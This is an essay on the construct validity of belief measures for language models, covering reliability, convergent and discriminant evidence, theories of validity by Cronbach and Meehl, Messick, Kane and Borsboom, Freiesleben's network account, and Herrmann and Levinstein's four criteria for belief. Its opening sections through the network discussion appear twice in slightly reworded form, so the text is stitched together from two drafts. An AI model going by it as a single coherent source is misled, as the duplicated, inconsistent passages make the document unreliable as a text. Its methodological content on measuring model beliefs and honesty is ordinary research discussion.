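# Construct Validity of Belief Measures for Language Models: Written Arguments and Measured Evidence

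## What a belief measure claims, and the kinds of evidence for its validity

Construct validity is the degree to which theory and evidence support reading a test score as a measure of a construct, which is a property that nobody can observe directly. Intelligence, anxiety and attitude to religion are constructs, because a tester has to infer them from what people say and do. The term comes from an American Psychological Association committee that worked out, between 1950 and 1954, what researchers should investigate before a test is published. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is its founding text.

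Researchers now face the same problem with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Knowing whether a model believes what it tells people helps in judging whether it is honest and in predicting what it will do when it acts on its own. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so researchers ask the model, watch its decisions, read its activations (the numbers its network computes while it processes a text) or give it questionnaires. A belief measure is any fixed procedure that turns a model's outputs or activations into a score for whether, or how strongly, the model believes a proposition.

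### A toy measure with five readings

In an invented example, a researcher writes 200 statements, half of them true, and asks a model to rate each from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The model rates "Copper conducts electricity" 99 and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" 6. The researcher calls these numbers the model's degrees of belief.

The ratings may measure belief, if belief means roughly that the model takes a statement to be true and uses it when it answers other questions, reasons and chooses. But four other constructs would produce much the same ratings. The ratings may show only factual accuracy, or how well the model's answers match an encyclopedia, which doesn't capture the false things a model can also believe. They may track plausibility, or how closely a sentence resembles what usually appears in sober text. They may track popular opinion. Or they may reflect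 obedience to the prompt, with the model giving whatever number the request seems to call for, so that it would give a medieval monk's ratings just as readily if asked for them.

All five readings predict a high number for the copper statement. Their predictions differ on statements like "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", but a list may contain few of those. Suppose the ratings were all-or-nothing, that the model's beliefs and majority opinion each favored "true" for half of the 200 statements, and that the two agreed on 180. They would correlate at 0.8 (180 agreements minus 20 disagreements, divided by 200). A procedure that recorded only majority opinion would look like an excellent belief measure, and only the 20 statements on which the two disagree could show that it wasn't measuring the model's beliefs.

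### What would count for the toy measure, and what against

Reliability is how consistent a score is across repetitions, wordings or items. The researcher can test it by sending every statement ten times, rewording it and shuffling the list. The score looks reliable if "Electricity flows through copper" also gets a rating near 99. If a paraphrase moves ratings by thirty points, there is no single number to interpret. A score that reflected majority opinion would be just as repeatable, so reliability cannot distinguish between the five readings. For Cronbach and Meehl, whether high stability helps or hurts an interpretation depends on the theory of the construct, and under any sensible theory of belief, beliefs change with evidence. If a model reads a credible report of a bridge collapse and still rates "The bridge is open" at 95, its score is very repeatable but does not obviously reflect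 a belief.

Content evidence concerns the choice of items. The researcher defines a universe of statements and shows that the 200 are a fair sample of it. A random draw from geography, medicine, recent events and the model's own situation would support the measure's validity. If 190 of the statements are schoolbook facts, the scores support conclusions about schoolbook facts at most. With language models, the items may also have been in the training data. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, raises this problem for benchmarks, the standard problem sets on which researchers test models. If the researcher copied the statements from a published true-or-false quiz, the model may be recalling the answer key when it rates them.

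Evidence from internal structure comes from the relations among the item scores. A statement and its negation should get ratings that add up to about 100, and "Vienna lies on the Danube and has a cathedral" should not get a higher rating than either half alone. A model that gives 85 to "The Danube flows through Vienna" and 80 to its denial has a habit of agreeing. Test researchers have long known about such habits. Cronbach and Meehl cite an analysis of a reasoning test whose scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item. The usual check that all items rise and fall together suits a trait like dominance, where the theory implies that they should. It would be a mistake here, because a statement about copper implies nothing about the Danube. If ratings of 200 unrelated statements all drift upwards from one prompt to the next,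 a response habit is a more likely cause than a change in belief.

Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. The researcher might let the model stake points on the statements and compare the stakes with the ratings. Agreement supports the measure, especially on the 20 statements where belief and majority opinion differ. If the stakes and ratings disagree, the problem could be the ratings, the stakes, or the conception of belief that led the researcher to expect agreement, and the correlation alone cannot show which. The methods must also differ substantially. A 0-to-100 rating and a 1-to-7 rating share the request, the format and any tendency the model has to agree with statements, and the two scores can agree for those reasons alone. Psychometricians call this effect shared method variance.

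Discriminant evidence shows that the score separates the construct from others it could be confused with. Cronbach and Meehl work through an invented test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Perhaps the test measures proneness to anxiety, perhaps academic aspiration. If it turns out to have next to no correlation with social class, vocational aim and value orientation, it is fairly safe to drop aspiration. For the toy measure, the researcher can ask the model separately what share of people would call each statement true. A truth rating of 8 for the lightning myth beside an estimate that 70 per cent of people accept it would count in favour. Ratings that follow the estimated share on every myth would sink the measure. (The multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table that crosses several constructs with several methods, combines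 convergent and discriminant evidence in one design.)

Sometimes we can roughly estimate the overlap. Cronbach and Meehl reason that if creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of its reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, this tentatively suggests that at least 36 per cent is relevant. The creative share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to our ratings if they correlate 0.40 with statement length, on a list where length is unrelated to what a model would believe. It does not apply to popular opinion, because popular opinion does overlap with belief.

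Model size can also confound comparisons between models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted statistical models to results from a public leaderboard. Standard factor analysis, the method psychologists use to extract abilities from test scores, produced a dominant "capability" that seemed to be a proxy for model size. Larger models do better at most things, so if toy scores from fifty models correlate with another test of belief, size may fully explain the correlation. Comparing statements within one model avoids this problem.

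A measure has predictive evidence when its scores forecast behaviour that was not used to compute them. Suppose the model rates "The 8:15 to Graz runs on Sundays" at 10 and later has to plan a Sunday trip. It should avoid the 8:15. If it books that train and keeps making similar choices, that is evidence against the ratings' validity. The test is strongest when the model is wrong about the timetable, because its belief and the facts then predict different bookings. Varied successes are also stronger evidence than the same number of near-identical ones, because few rival constructs could produce them all. Cronbach and Meehl describe a personality scale on which hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils who later dropped out of high school all scored high. It is hard to describe simply what these groups share, yet clinicians who knew the scale would have guessed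 each result.

Known-groups evidence requires cases that the researcher knows, independently of the score, to differ on the construct. In the classic example, church members and people who never went to church scored differently on a scale of attitude to the church. Finding no difference would have counted heavily against the scale, though a perfect split would also have been suspicious because attendance is not the same as attitude. With a model, the researcher can train one copy further on documents that treat an invented claim as true. The trained copy should then rate that claim higher than the original does. The difference would mean less if the original gave the same high rating when simply prompted to pretend the claim was true. Human testers have the same worry about applicants who are told to "make yourself look good to an employer" instead of "tell the truth". They also worry about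 coaching, which may improve a pupil's schoolwork or only their test-taking. Training that changes only the model's rating is like coaching that improves only test-taking.

The last kind of evidence is the consequences of use. Suppose a company releases only models with good toy ratings, and its engineers begin to train on the ratings. Scores go up while the decisions get worse. Educational testers have argued for decades over whether such consequences bear on validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what scores mean and support for what people do with them. The distinction is reasonable, since a company can set a foolish threshold on a good measure. But in our example the use also changes what the scores mean, because training on the ratings produces a different model,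 and evidence from the old one no longer covers it.

### Three accounts of what validity is

The main theorists of validity disagree about what all this evidence must jointly establish. Cronbach and Meehl start from a view in the philosophy of science that making clear what a thing is means setting out the laws in which it occurs. They call the interlocking system of laws a nomological network (*nomos* is Greek for law). The laws may be merely statistical, and some of them must involve observable things. A small network for belief might contain four laws: evidence for a claim strengthens belief in it; belief in a claim spreads to what obviously follows from it; belief together with a goal shapes choices; and a speaker with reason to be candid asserts what it believes. If the ratings are substituted for "belief", each law becomes a prediction.

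*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports such a check for Chiron, a system that infers people's psychological traits from records such as social-media posts, essays and survey answers. The paper compares 150 relations among 60 constructs, taken from published studies, with the relations among Chiron's own scores. The two sets correlated at between 0.81 and 0.82 in three datasets, and the direction matched in more than 91 per cent of pairs. This close agreement would be weaker evidence of validity if Chiron had learned the published relations in training, because it could then reproduce them while measuring individual people badly.

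When a prediction fails, the test, the theoretical network or the experiment may be at fault. Cronbach and Meehl let investigators revise the network, provided they then test the revised version on new data. They also insist that investigators share a network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, a result that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it doesn't. Researchers who define "belief" differently are likely to have the same disagreement about a belief measure.

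A different tradition developed in educational testing, where scores decide who gets a place or a licence. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, treats validity as a matter of degree that new findings can raise or lower. His later *Validity of Psychological Assessment* rejects the old division into content, criterion and construct validity as fragmented, and argues for one concept that covers both the meaning of scores and the social consequences of their use. On this view, a tester validates an inference or an action. The toy ratings might be a sound basis for predicting that a model will repeat the claim tomorrow but a poor one for judging that the model is safe to release.

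Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned that idea into a working method. He thought testers collected whatever evidence was convenient because the literature offered plenty of guidance on how to collect each kind but little on which kind to collect. In his method, the interpretive argument is the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision, and the validity argument is the case for believing that chain. Testers should first collect evidence on the assumptions that seem most doubtful at the outset.

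Kane's validity argument must include evidence for the inferences that need it, though he allows some assumptions to rest on theory or common sense. Cronbach and Meehl had been blunter, writing that the task of defending a claim of construct validity is "not to be satisfied by a discourse without data". Practice in psychology has lagged behind this standard. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that nobody therefore knows how valid many popular measures are. Papers on language models often explain in a few paragraphs why their score should reflect the construct, but give no data to support the explanation.

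*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the world, regardless of what anyone has shown. The paper concludes that validation research should study the process by which the attribute affects the score, and stop studying how the attribute relates to other attributes. For the toy measure to be valid, some state inside the model would have to differ between "Copper conducts electricity" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and that difference would have to cause the scores of 99 and 6.

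### The case for networks in language-model research

Freiesleben argues largely by elimination that the network account best suits current research on models. He writes about capabilities such as reasoning, but most of the argument also applies to belief.

Freiesleben finds the causal account too demanding. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble reasoning. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a network produce which behaviour, could in principle identify such an attribute, but its successes so far mostly concern narrow matters, such as a location like Paris or the addition of numbers. A defender of the causal account might reserve words like "reasoning" for humans, which Freiesleben considers too restrictive because the words are so useful for describing and predicting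 models. Or the defender might equate the capability with the behaviour itself. But one behaviour does not cause another, so this leaves only a pattern of correlations, as in the network account.

He objects that Messick and Kane say too little about the construct. Their account covers so much, including the ethics of test use, that it gives little help in working out what "reasoning" is, and Kane himself grants that theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

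Freiesleben recommends a four-step procedure. First, researchers draw the network before writing any tests. Second, they build and check tests for narrow tasks. Third, they combine the results into capability scores and check whether the correlations across models match the network. Finally, they resolve any conflicts, suspecting the benchmark first. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human cognitive abilities under which reasoning should correlate with working memory. Researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same models, whereas psychologists struggle to test the same people on dozens of constructs.

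Freiesleben wants to start from a human map of reasoning so that "reasoning" keeps the meaning readers will give it, and he accepts that the map may need redrawing. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) is more pessimistic, because the map for models could be completely different, and measures of the human construct could not then measure the model's. Starting from a human map is harder for belief than for reasoning, because belief has no ready-made map of comparable standing. Philosophers have proposed four criteria for belief in a model, which could serve as a starting point.

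Borsboom and colleagues would reply to Freiesleben with a sentence that Freiesleben quotes, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". The toy measure illustrates this. Majority opinion agrees with belief on 180 statements out of 200, so it will occupy nearly the same place in any network of correlations. They could add that causes are easier to study in a model than in a person, because a researcher can train a claim into a copy of the model, or alter its activations halfway through a sentence, and see whether the rating changes. Freiesleben's answer is that real causal structure would show up in correlations, so fit with the network is at least a necessary condition for validity. This is right, but it doesn't settle whether belief or something closely correlated with it produced the number, which is the question a belief measure raises. For belief, I would focus on the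 causal question and use the network as a source of predictions.

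## What a belief measure claims, and the kinds of evidence for its validity

Construct validity is the degree to which theory and evidence support reading a test score as a measure of a construct, which is psychologists' term for a property that nobody can observe directly. Intelligence, anxiety and attitude to religion are constructs because a tester has to infer them from what people say and do. The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked out, between 1950 and 1954, what researchers should investigate before a test is published. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the founding text.

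Researchers now face the same problem with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from text to predict the next word. Knowing whether a model believes what it tells people helps in judging whether it is honest and in predicting what it will do when it acts on its own. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so researchers ask the model, watch its decisions, give it questionnaires, or read its activations (the numbers its network computes while it processes a text). A belief measure is any fixed procedure that turns a model's outputs or activations into a score for whether, or how strongly, the model believes a proposition.

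### A toy measure with five readings

In a hypothetical study, a researcher writes 200 statements, half of them true, and asks a model to rate each from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The model rates "Copper conducts electricity" 99 and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" 6. The researcher calls these numbers the model's degrees of belief.

The ratings may measure belief, if belief means roughly that the model takes a statement to be true and uses it when it answers other questions, reasons and chooses. But four other constructs would produce much the same ratings. The first is factual accuracy, or how well the model's answers match an encyclopedia, which differs from belief because a model can also believe false things. The second is plausibility, or how closely a sentence resembles what usually appears in sober text. The third is popular opinion. The fourth is obedience to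 the prompt, in which case the model gives whatever number the request seems to call for, and would give a medieval monk's ratings just as readily if asked.

All five readings predict a high number for the copper statement. Their predictions differ on statements like "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", and a list may contain few of those. Suppose every rating were either "true" or "false", that half of the 200 statements were true according to the model's beliefs and half were true according to majority opinion, and that the two agreed on 180. They would then correlate at 0.8 (180 agreements minus 20 disagreements, divided by 200). A procedure that recorded only majority opinion would look like an excellent belief measure, and the error could be detected only on the 20 statements where the two disagree.

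### What would count for the toy measure, and what against

Reliability is how far a score repeats itself across repetitions, wordings or items. A researcher can test it by sending every statement ten times, rewording it and shuffling the list. It is a good sign if "Electricity flows through copper" also gets a rating near 99. If a paraphrase moves ratings by thirty points, there is no single score to interpret. But a score that tracked majority opinion would repeat just as well, so reliability cannot separate the five readings. Cronbach and Meehl argue that whether high stability helps or hurts an interpretation depends on the theory of the construct, and under any sensible theory of belief, beliefs change with evidence. If a model reads a credible report of a bridge collapse and still rates "The bridge is open" at 95, its score is very repeatable but doesn't obviously reflect a belief.

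To provide content evidence, the researcher defines a universe of statements and shows that the 200 items are a fair sample of it. A random draw from geography, medicine, recent events and the model's own situation would support the measure. If 190 of the statements are schoolbook facts, the scores support conclusions about schoolbook facts at most. The items may also have been in the model's training data, a problem Freiesleben (2026) raises for benchmarks in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. If the researcher copied the statements from a published true-or-false quiz, the ratings may reproduce a memorized answer key.

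Evidence from internal structure comes from the relations among item scores. A statement and its negation should get ratings that add up to about 100, and "Vienna lies on the Danube and has a cathedral" should not rate higher than either half alone. A model that gives 85 to "The Danube flows through Vienna" and 80 to its denial has a habit of agreeing. Cronbach and Meehl cite an analysis of a reasoning test whose scores depended heavily on a similar habit, a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true" whatever the item. The usual check, whether all items rise and fall together, suits a trait like dominance, where the theory predicts that they will, but not beliefs about unrelated subjects such as copper and the Danube. If ratings of 200 unrelated statements all drift upwards from one prompt to the next, a response habit is a likelier cause than a change in belief.

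Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. The researcher might let the model stake points on the statements and compare the stakes with the ratings. Agreement supports the measure, especially on the 20 statements where belief and majority opinion differ. Disagreement is evidence against the ratings, the stakes, or the theory of belief that predicted agreement, but the correlation alone cannot show which. The methods also have to be substantially different. A 0-to-100 rating and a 1-to-7 rating share the request, the format and any tendency of the model to agree with statements, and the two scores can match for those reasons alone. Psychometricians call this shared method variance.

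Discriminant evidence shows that the score separates the construct from others that a researcher could mistake for it. Cronbach and Meehl work through an invented test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Perhaps the test measures proneness to anxiety, perhaps academic aspiration. If it turns out to have next to no correlation with social class, vocational aim and value orientation, it is fairly safe to drop aspiration. For the toy measure, the researcher can ask the model separately what share of people would call each statement true. A truth rating of 8 for the lightning myth, beside an estimate that 70 per cent of people accept it, would count in favour. Ratings that follow the estimated share on every myth would sink the measure. (The multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table that crosses several constructs with several methods,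 combines convergent and discriminant evidence in one design.)

One can sometimes roughly estimate the overlap. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, this tentatively suggests that at least 36 per cent is relevant, which puts the relevant share between 36 and 84 per cent. The same arithmetic applies if the toy ratings correlate 0.40 with statement length, on a list where length is unrelated to what a model would believe. It does not apply to a correlation with popular opinion, because popular opinion overlaps with belief.

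Differences in model size can also distort comparisons between models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted statistical models to results from a public leaderboard. Standard factor analysis, the method psychologists use to extract abilities from test scores, produced a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for model size. If toy scores from fifty models correlate with another test of belief, the only reason may be that larger models do better at most things. Comparing statements within one model avoids this problem.

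Predictive evidence is success in forecasting behaviour that was not used to compute the score. Suppose the model rates "The 8:15 to Graz runs on Sundays" at 10 and later has to plan a Sunday trip. It should avoid that train. If it books the 8:15, and keeps acting against its ratings in this way, there is reason to doubt that the ratings measure belief. The test is strongest when the model is wrong about the timetable, because its belief and the facts then predict different bookings. Varied successes are also stronger evidence than the same number of near-identical ones, because few rival constructs could produce them all. Cronbach and Meehl describe a personality scale on which high scorers included hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils who later dropped out of high school. A plain description that fits all three groups is hard to find, yet clinicians who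 knew the scale would have guessed each result.

Known-groups evidence requires cases that the researcher knows, independently of the score, to differ on the construct. In the classic example, church members and non-churchgoers scored differently on a scale of attitude to the church. Finding no difference would have counted heavily against the scale, though a perfect split would also have been suspicious, since attendance is not the same as attitude. With a model, the researcher can train one copy further on documents that treat an invented claim as true. The trained copy should then rate that claim higher than the original does. This difference would be weaker evidence if the original gave the same high rating when a prompt told it to pretend the claim was true. Researchers who test people have the same worry about applicants told to "make yourself look good to an employer" instead of "tell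 the truth". They also worry that coaching may improve only a pupil's test-taking and not the pupil's schoolwork, just as further training may change only the model's rating.

The last kind of evidence concerns the consequences of use. For example, a company might release only models with good toy ratings, and its engineers might then begin to train on the ratings, so that scores go up while the decisions get worse. Theorists of testing disagree over whether this bears on validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what scores mean and support for what people do with them. He has a point, since a company can set a foolish threshold on a good measure. But in the example the use also changes what the scores mean, because evidence from the model before it was trained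 on the ratings no longer covers the model after training.

### Three accounts of what validity is

The main theorists of validity disagree about what all this evidence must jointly show. Cronbach and Meehl start from the view, taken from the philosophy of science, that making clear what a thing is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the interlocking system of these laws a nomological network (*nomos* is Greek for law). The laws may be statistical, and some of them must involve things one can observe. A small network for belief might contain four laws: evidence for a claim strengthens belief in it; belief in a claim spreads to what obviously follows from it; belief together with a goal shapes choices; and a speaker with reason to be candid asserts what it believes. Each law becomes a prediction when the ratings are substituted for "belief".

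*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tests Chiron, a system that infers people's psychological traits from records such as social-media posts, essays and survey answers. It compares 150 relations among 60 constructs, taken from published studies, with the relations among Chiron's own scores. The two sets correlated at 0.81 to 0.82 in three datasets, and the direction matched in more than 91 per cent of pairs. This close agreement would be weaker evidence of validity if Chiron had learned the published relations in training, because it could then reproduce them while measuring individual people badly.

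When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theoretical network or the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl allow the investigator to revise the network, provided the revised version is then tested on new data. They also require investigators to share a network, because people who define a construct differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid can convince the first that it isn't. "Belief" is prone to the same problem because researchers can also define it differently.

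Educational testing developed a different tradition. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, treats validity as a matter of degree that new findings can raise or lower. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, rejected the old division into content, criterion and construct validity as fragmented, and argued for one concept that covers both the meaning of scores and the social consequences of using them. On this view, a tester validates an inference or action based on test scores. The toy ratings might be a sound basis for inferring that the model will repeat the claim tomorrow, but a poor one for concluding that it is safe to release.

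Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned that idea into a working method. He thought testers could learn a good deal from the literature about how to collect each kind of evidence but little about which kind to collect, which encouraged them to collect whatever was convenient. He proposed that they set out two arguments. The interpretive argument is the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision. The validity argument is the case for believing that chain, and testers should first collect evidence on the assumptions that seem most doubtful beforehand.

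Kane's validity argument is meant to include evidence for the inferences that need it, though he allows some assumptions to rest on theory or common sense. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that defending a claim of construct validity is a task "not to be satisfied by a discourse without data". In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben judges that researchers who test language models have largely ignored such standards when designing benchmarks. A paper may explain in a few paragraphs why its score should reflect the construct but give no data to support this.

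In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the world, whether or not anyone has shown it. They conclude that validation research should study how the attribute affects the score and stop studying how the attribute relates to other attributes. For the toy measure to be valid, some state inside the model would have to differ between "Copper conducts electricity" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and that difference would have to cause the scores of 99 and 6.

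### The case for networks in language-model research

Freiesleben argues, largely by ruling out the alternatives, that the network account best suits current research on models. He writes about capabilities such as reasoning, but most of his argument also applies to belief.

Freiesleben finds the causal account too demanding. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble reasoning. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a network produce which behaviour, could in principle identify such an attribute, but its successes so far mostly concern narrow matters, such as a location like Paris or the addition of numbers. A defender of the causal account could reserve words like "reasoning" for humans, but Freiesleben considers this too restrictive because the words are so useful for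 describing and predicting models. The defender could instead equate the capability with the behaviour itself, but one behaviour does not generally cause another, so this leaves only a pattern of correlations, which is the network account.

His complaint about Messick and Kane is that they say too little about the construct itself. Their account covers so much, including the ethics of test use, that it gives little help in working out what "reasoning" is. Kane himself grants that theoretical constructs usually need a network behind them.

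Freiesleben recommends a four-step procedure. Researchers first draw the network, before they write any tests. They then build and check tests for narrow tasks. Next, they combine these into capability scores and see whether the correlations across models match the network. Finally, they resolve any conflicts, suspecting the benchmark first. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human cognitive abilities under which reasoning should correlate with working memory. Psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, but researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same models.

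Freiesleben wants to start from the human nomological network, the set of relations expected between a construct, other constructs and observations, so that "reasoning" keeps the meaning readers will give it. He accepts that the network may need revising. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing that the network for models could be completely different, in which case measures of the human construct could not measure the model's. Starting from a human network is harder for belief than for reasoning, because belief has no ready-made network of comparable standing. Philosophers have made a start by proposing four criteria for belief in a model.

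Borsboom and colleagues could reply to Freiesleben with a sentence that Freiesleben quotes: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". In the toy measure, majority opinion agrees with belief on 180 of 200 statements, so it will occupy nearly the same place in any network of correlations. They could add that causes are easier to study in a model than in a person, because a researcher can train a claim into a copy of the model, or alter its activations halfway through a sentence, and see whether the rating changes. Freiesleben answers that real causal structure would show up in correlations, so fit with the network is at least a necessary condition. This is right, but such fit doesn't show whether the number was produced by belief or by something closely correlated with it. Validation of a belief measure should therefore focus on the causal question and use the network mainly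 as a source of predictions.

Kane would reply by starting with the conclusions people want to draw from a score. Even a complete network for belief would not settle which of them a rating of 90 supports. Concluding that the model will repeat the claim in another conversation takes few further assumptions, but concluding that it lied when it denied the claim requires assumptions about what it understood and what it was trying to do. Freiesleben does not really dispute this; he expects the network account to borrow from Messick and Kane once attention shifts to the legal and ethical uses of scores.

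### Which links prose can settle

Kane's method is also the easiest way to see where reasons alone are enough. The toy measure's chain of inferences runs from the definition of belief to an accusation of lying.

| Link in the chain | Can prose settle it? | A result that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "Belief" means a state the model draws on when it answers, reasons and chooses | Yes, as a stipulation | None; a critic can only propose a better definition |
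| The 200 statements fairly sample the chosen domain | Mostly; exposure in training needs a check | The model can recite the quiz that the statements came from |
| Each rating is stable enough to interpret | No | A paraphrase moves ratings by thirty points |
| The rating is more than compliance with the request | No | A hint about the wanted answer moves the rating and nothing else the model does |
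| The rating follows belief, and not accuracy, plausibility or popular opinion | No | On myths, the ratings follow the majority |
| The same state is at work outside the questionnaire | No | The model's plans and bets ignore its ratings |
| A rating above 90 followed by a denial is a lie | In part; what counts as a lie is a matter of definition | Many of the denials come from misread questions |

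A validity argument covers the whole table, and an author can write one without running any tests. Measured support comes from tests whose results could have contradicted the claimed reading of the score, and it applies only to particular links. Some tests provide no such support even when the measure passes them. If the researcher compares ratings with the truth on 200 statements as easy as the one about copper, the measure will pass, but so would a measure of accuracy, plausibility, popular opinion or obedience.

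Evidence for one link in the argument is not evidence for the next. Repeating every prompt ten times takes very little effort and yields a high reliability figure. Kane cites colleagues who thought reliability studies were appealing partly because they need no data beyond the test itself. But the repetitions don't support the doubtful links in the toy measure, which concern compliance, rival constructs and behaviour outside the questionnaire.

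## Four written standards for belief in a model, and what they leave to be measured

The first link in the toy measure's chain was a definition of belief. The clearest attempt to define belief for language models is *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024). They name four criteria that a state inside a model should meet before anyone treats it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The paper is a written argument that draws on earlier experiments but adds none of its own.

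Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they doubt that the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work on models. An economist can pay people for their forecasts by a formula under which honest reports earn the most on average. A model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. In 2024 a model's behaviour was also limited evidence, because it consisted mostly of text in reply to text. But researchers can read and alter every number in its network. So Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, a way the model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag to work out what to write. The usual instrument is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to distinguish, for instance, true statements from false ones using only the model's activations.

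### The criteria and the reasons for them

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to explain why models do so well, and false ones would not. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which they grant may be more appealing as philosophy. They decided against it because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the good text on the internet. Accuracy can't be enough, though, because the settled facts a test needs have other things in common, such as being easy to verify online or widely accepted, which the probe could be detecting instead. In one case they cite, a probe's accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the test included negated sentences.

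Coherence requires that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning not change the reading. The method must also work on combinations, so a probe that can read "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should be able to read the two joined by "and". Theories of rational belief require coherence, as does any sensible idea of measurement. If a model accepts "Seven is larger than two" and rejects "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", it isn't clear what the model believes. Researchers can also test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, they can check whether a model's degrees of belief that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd add up to one. But many other things are roughly coherent too, including what most Westerners believe, so coherence alone doesn't show that a probe is reading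 the model's own beliefs.

Uniformity requires the same representation, read in the same way, across subjects. A probe that works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities fails this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic because its main benefit is to let researchers read beliefs in areas where they don't already know the answers. They don't separately prove that uniformity is insufficient, but a probe for sentence length shows that it is, since it would work equally well on every subject without measuring belief.

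The use standard requires the model to draw on the representation as a belief when it generates text, because beliefs are ordinarily thought to guide action. Models also use many internal states that are not beliefs. For example, if a researcher edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are", but grammatical number is not a belief. Showing that a representation is used as a belief is harder than showing that it affects the output, because a belief's effect depends on the model's goal. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceitful one, but the two would write quite different things.

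### From criteria to tests

Herrmann and Levinstein describe some checks but don't fix a result that would count as failure. The table below supplies one for each criterion.

| Criterion | Test | Failing result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Apply the probe to well-known facts and falsehoods, half of them in negated form | On the negated half, it does no better than guessing | Known-groups, if one grants which statements the model believes |
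| Coherence | Compare readings for a statement, its denial and its paraphrases | A statement and its denial both read 0.8 | Internal structure |
| Uniformity | Train the probe on cities and apply it unchanged to medicine | It guesses, or swaps true and false | Content, because it shows how far the score holds beyond the sampled topics |
| Use | Push the model's tag for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, then ask which of two record players is cheaper | The answer stays the same | Predictive, with a causal check |

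In the record-player test, adapted from an example by Herrmann and Levinstein, one player costs $50 and the other $75. A model that uses the edited tag should recommend the second player "because it is cheaper". That specific mistake is better evidence of use than generally worse answers, which any clumsy edit to the model's activations could cause. Researchers can also test use without editing anything, by checking whether the model's decisions fit its stated probabilities.

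An old and exact version of the coherence test checks whether a model's probabilities allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each fair by those probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its denial. By those probabilities, 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. Buying both tickets costs $1.30 and returns $1 either way, a certain loss of 30 cents. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) applies this test to models' probabilities for future political, economic and technological events. It also elicits the same probabilities together in a single chat, which is a weaker test because it covers only one context.

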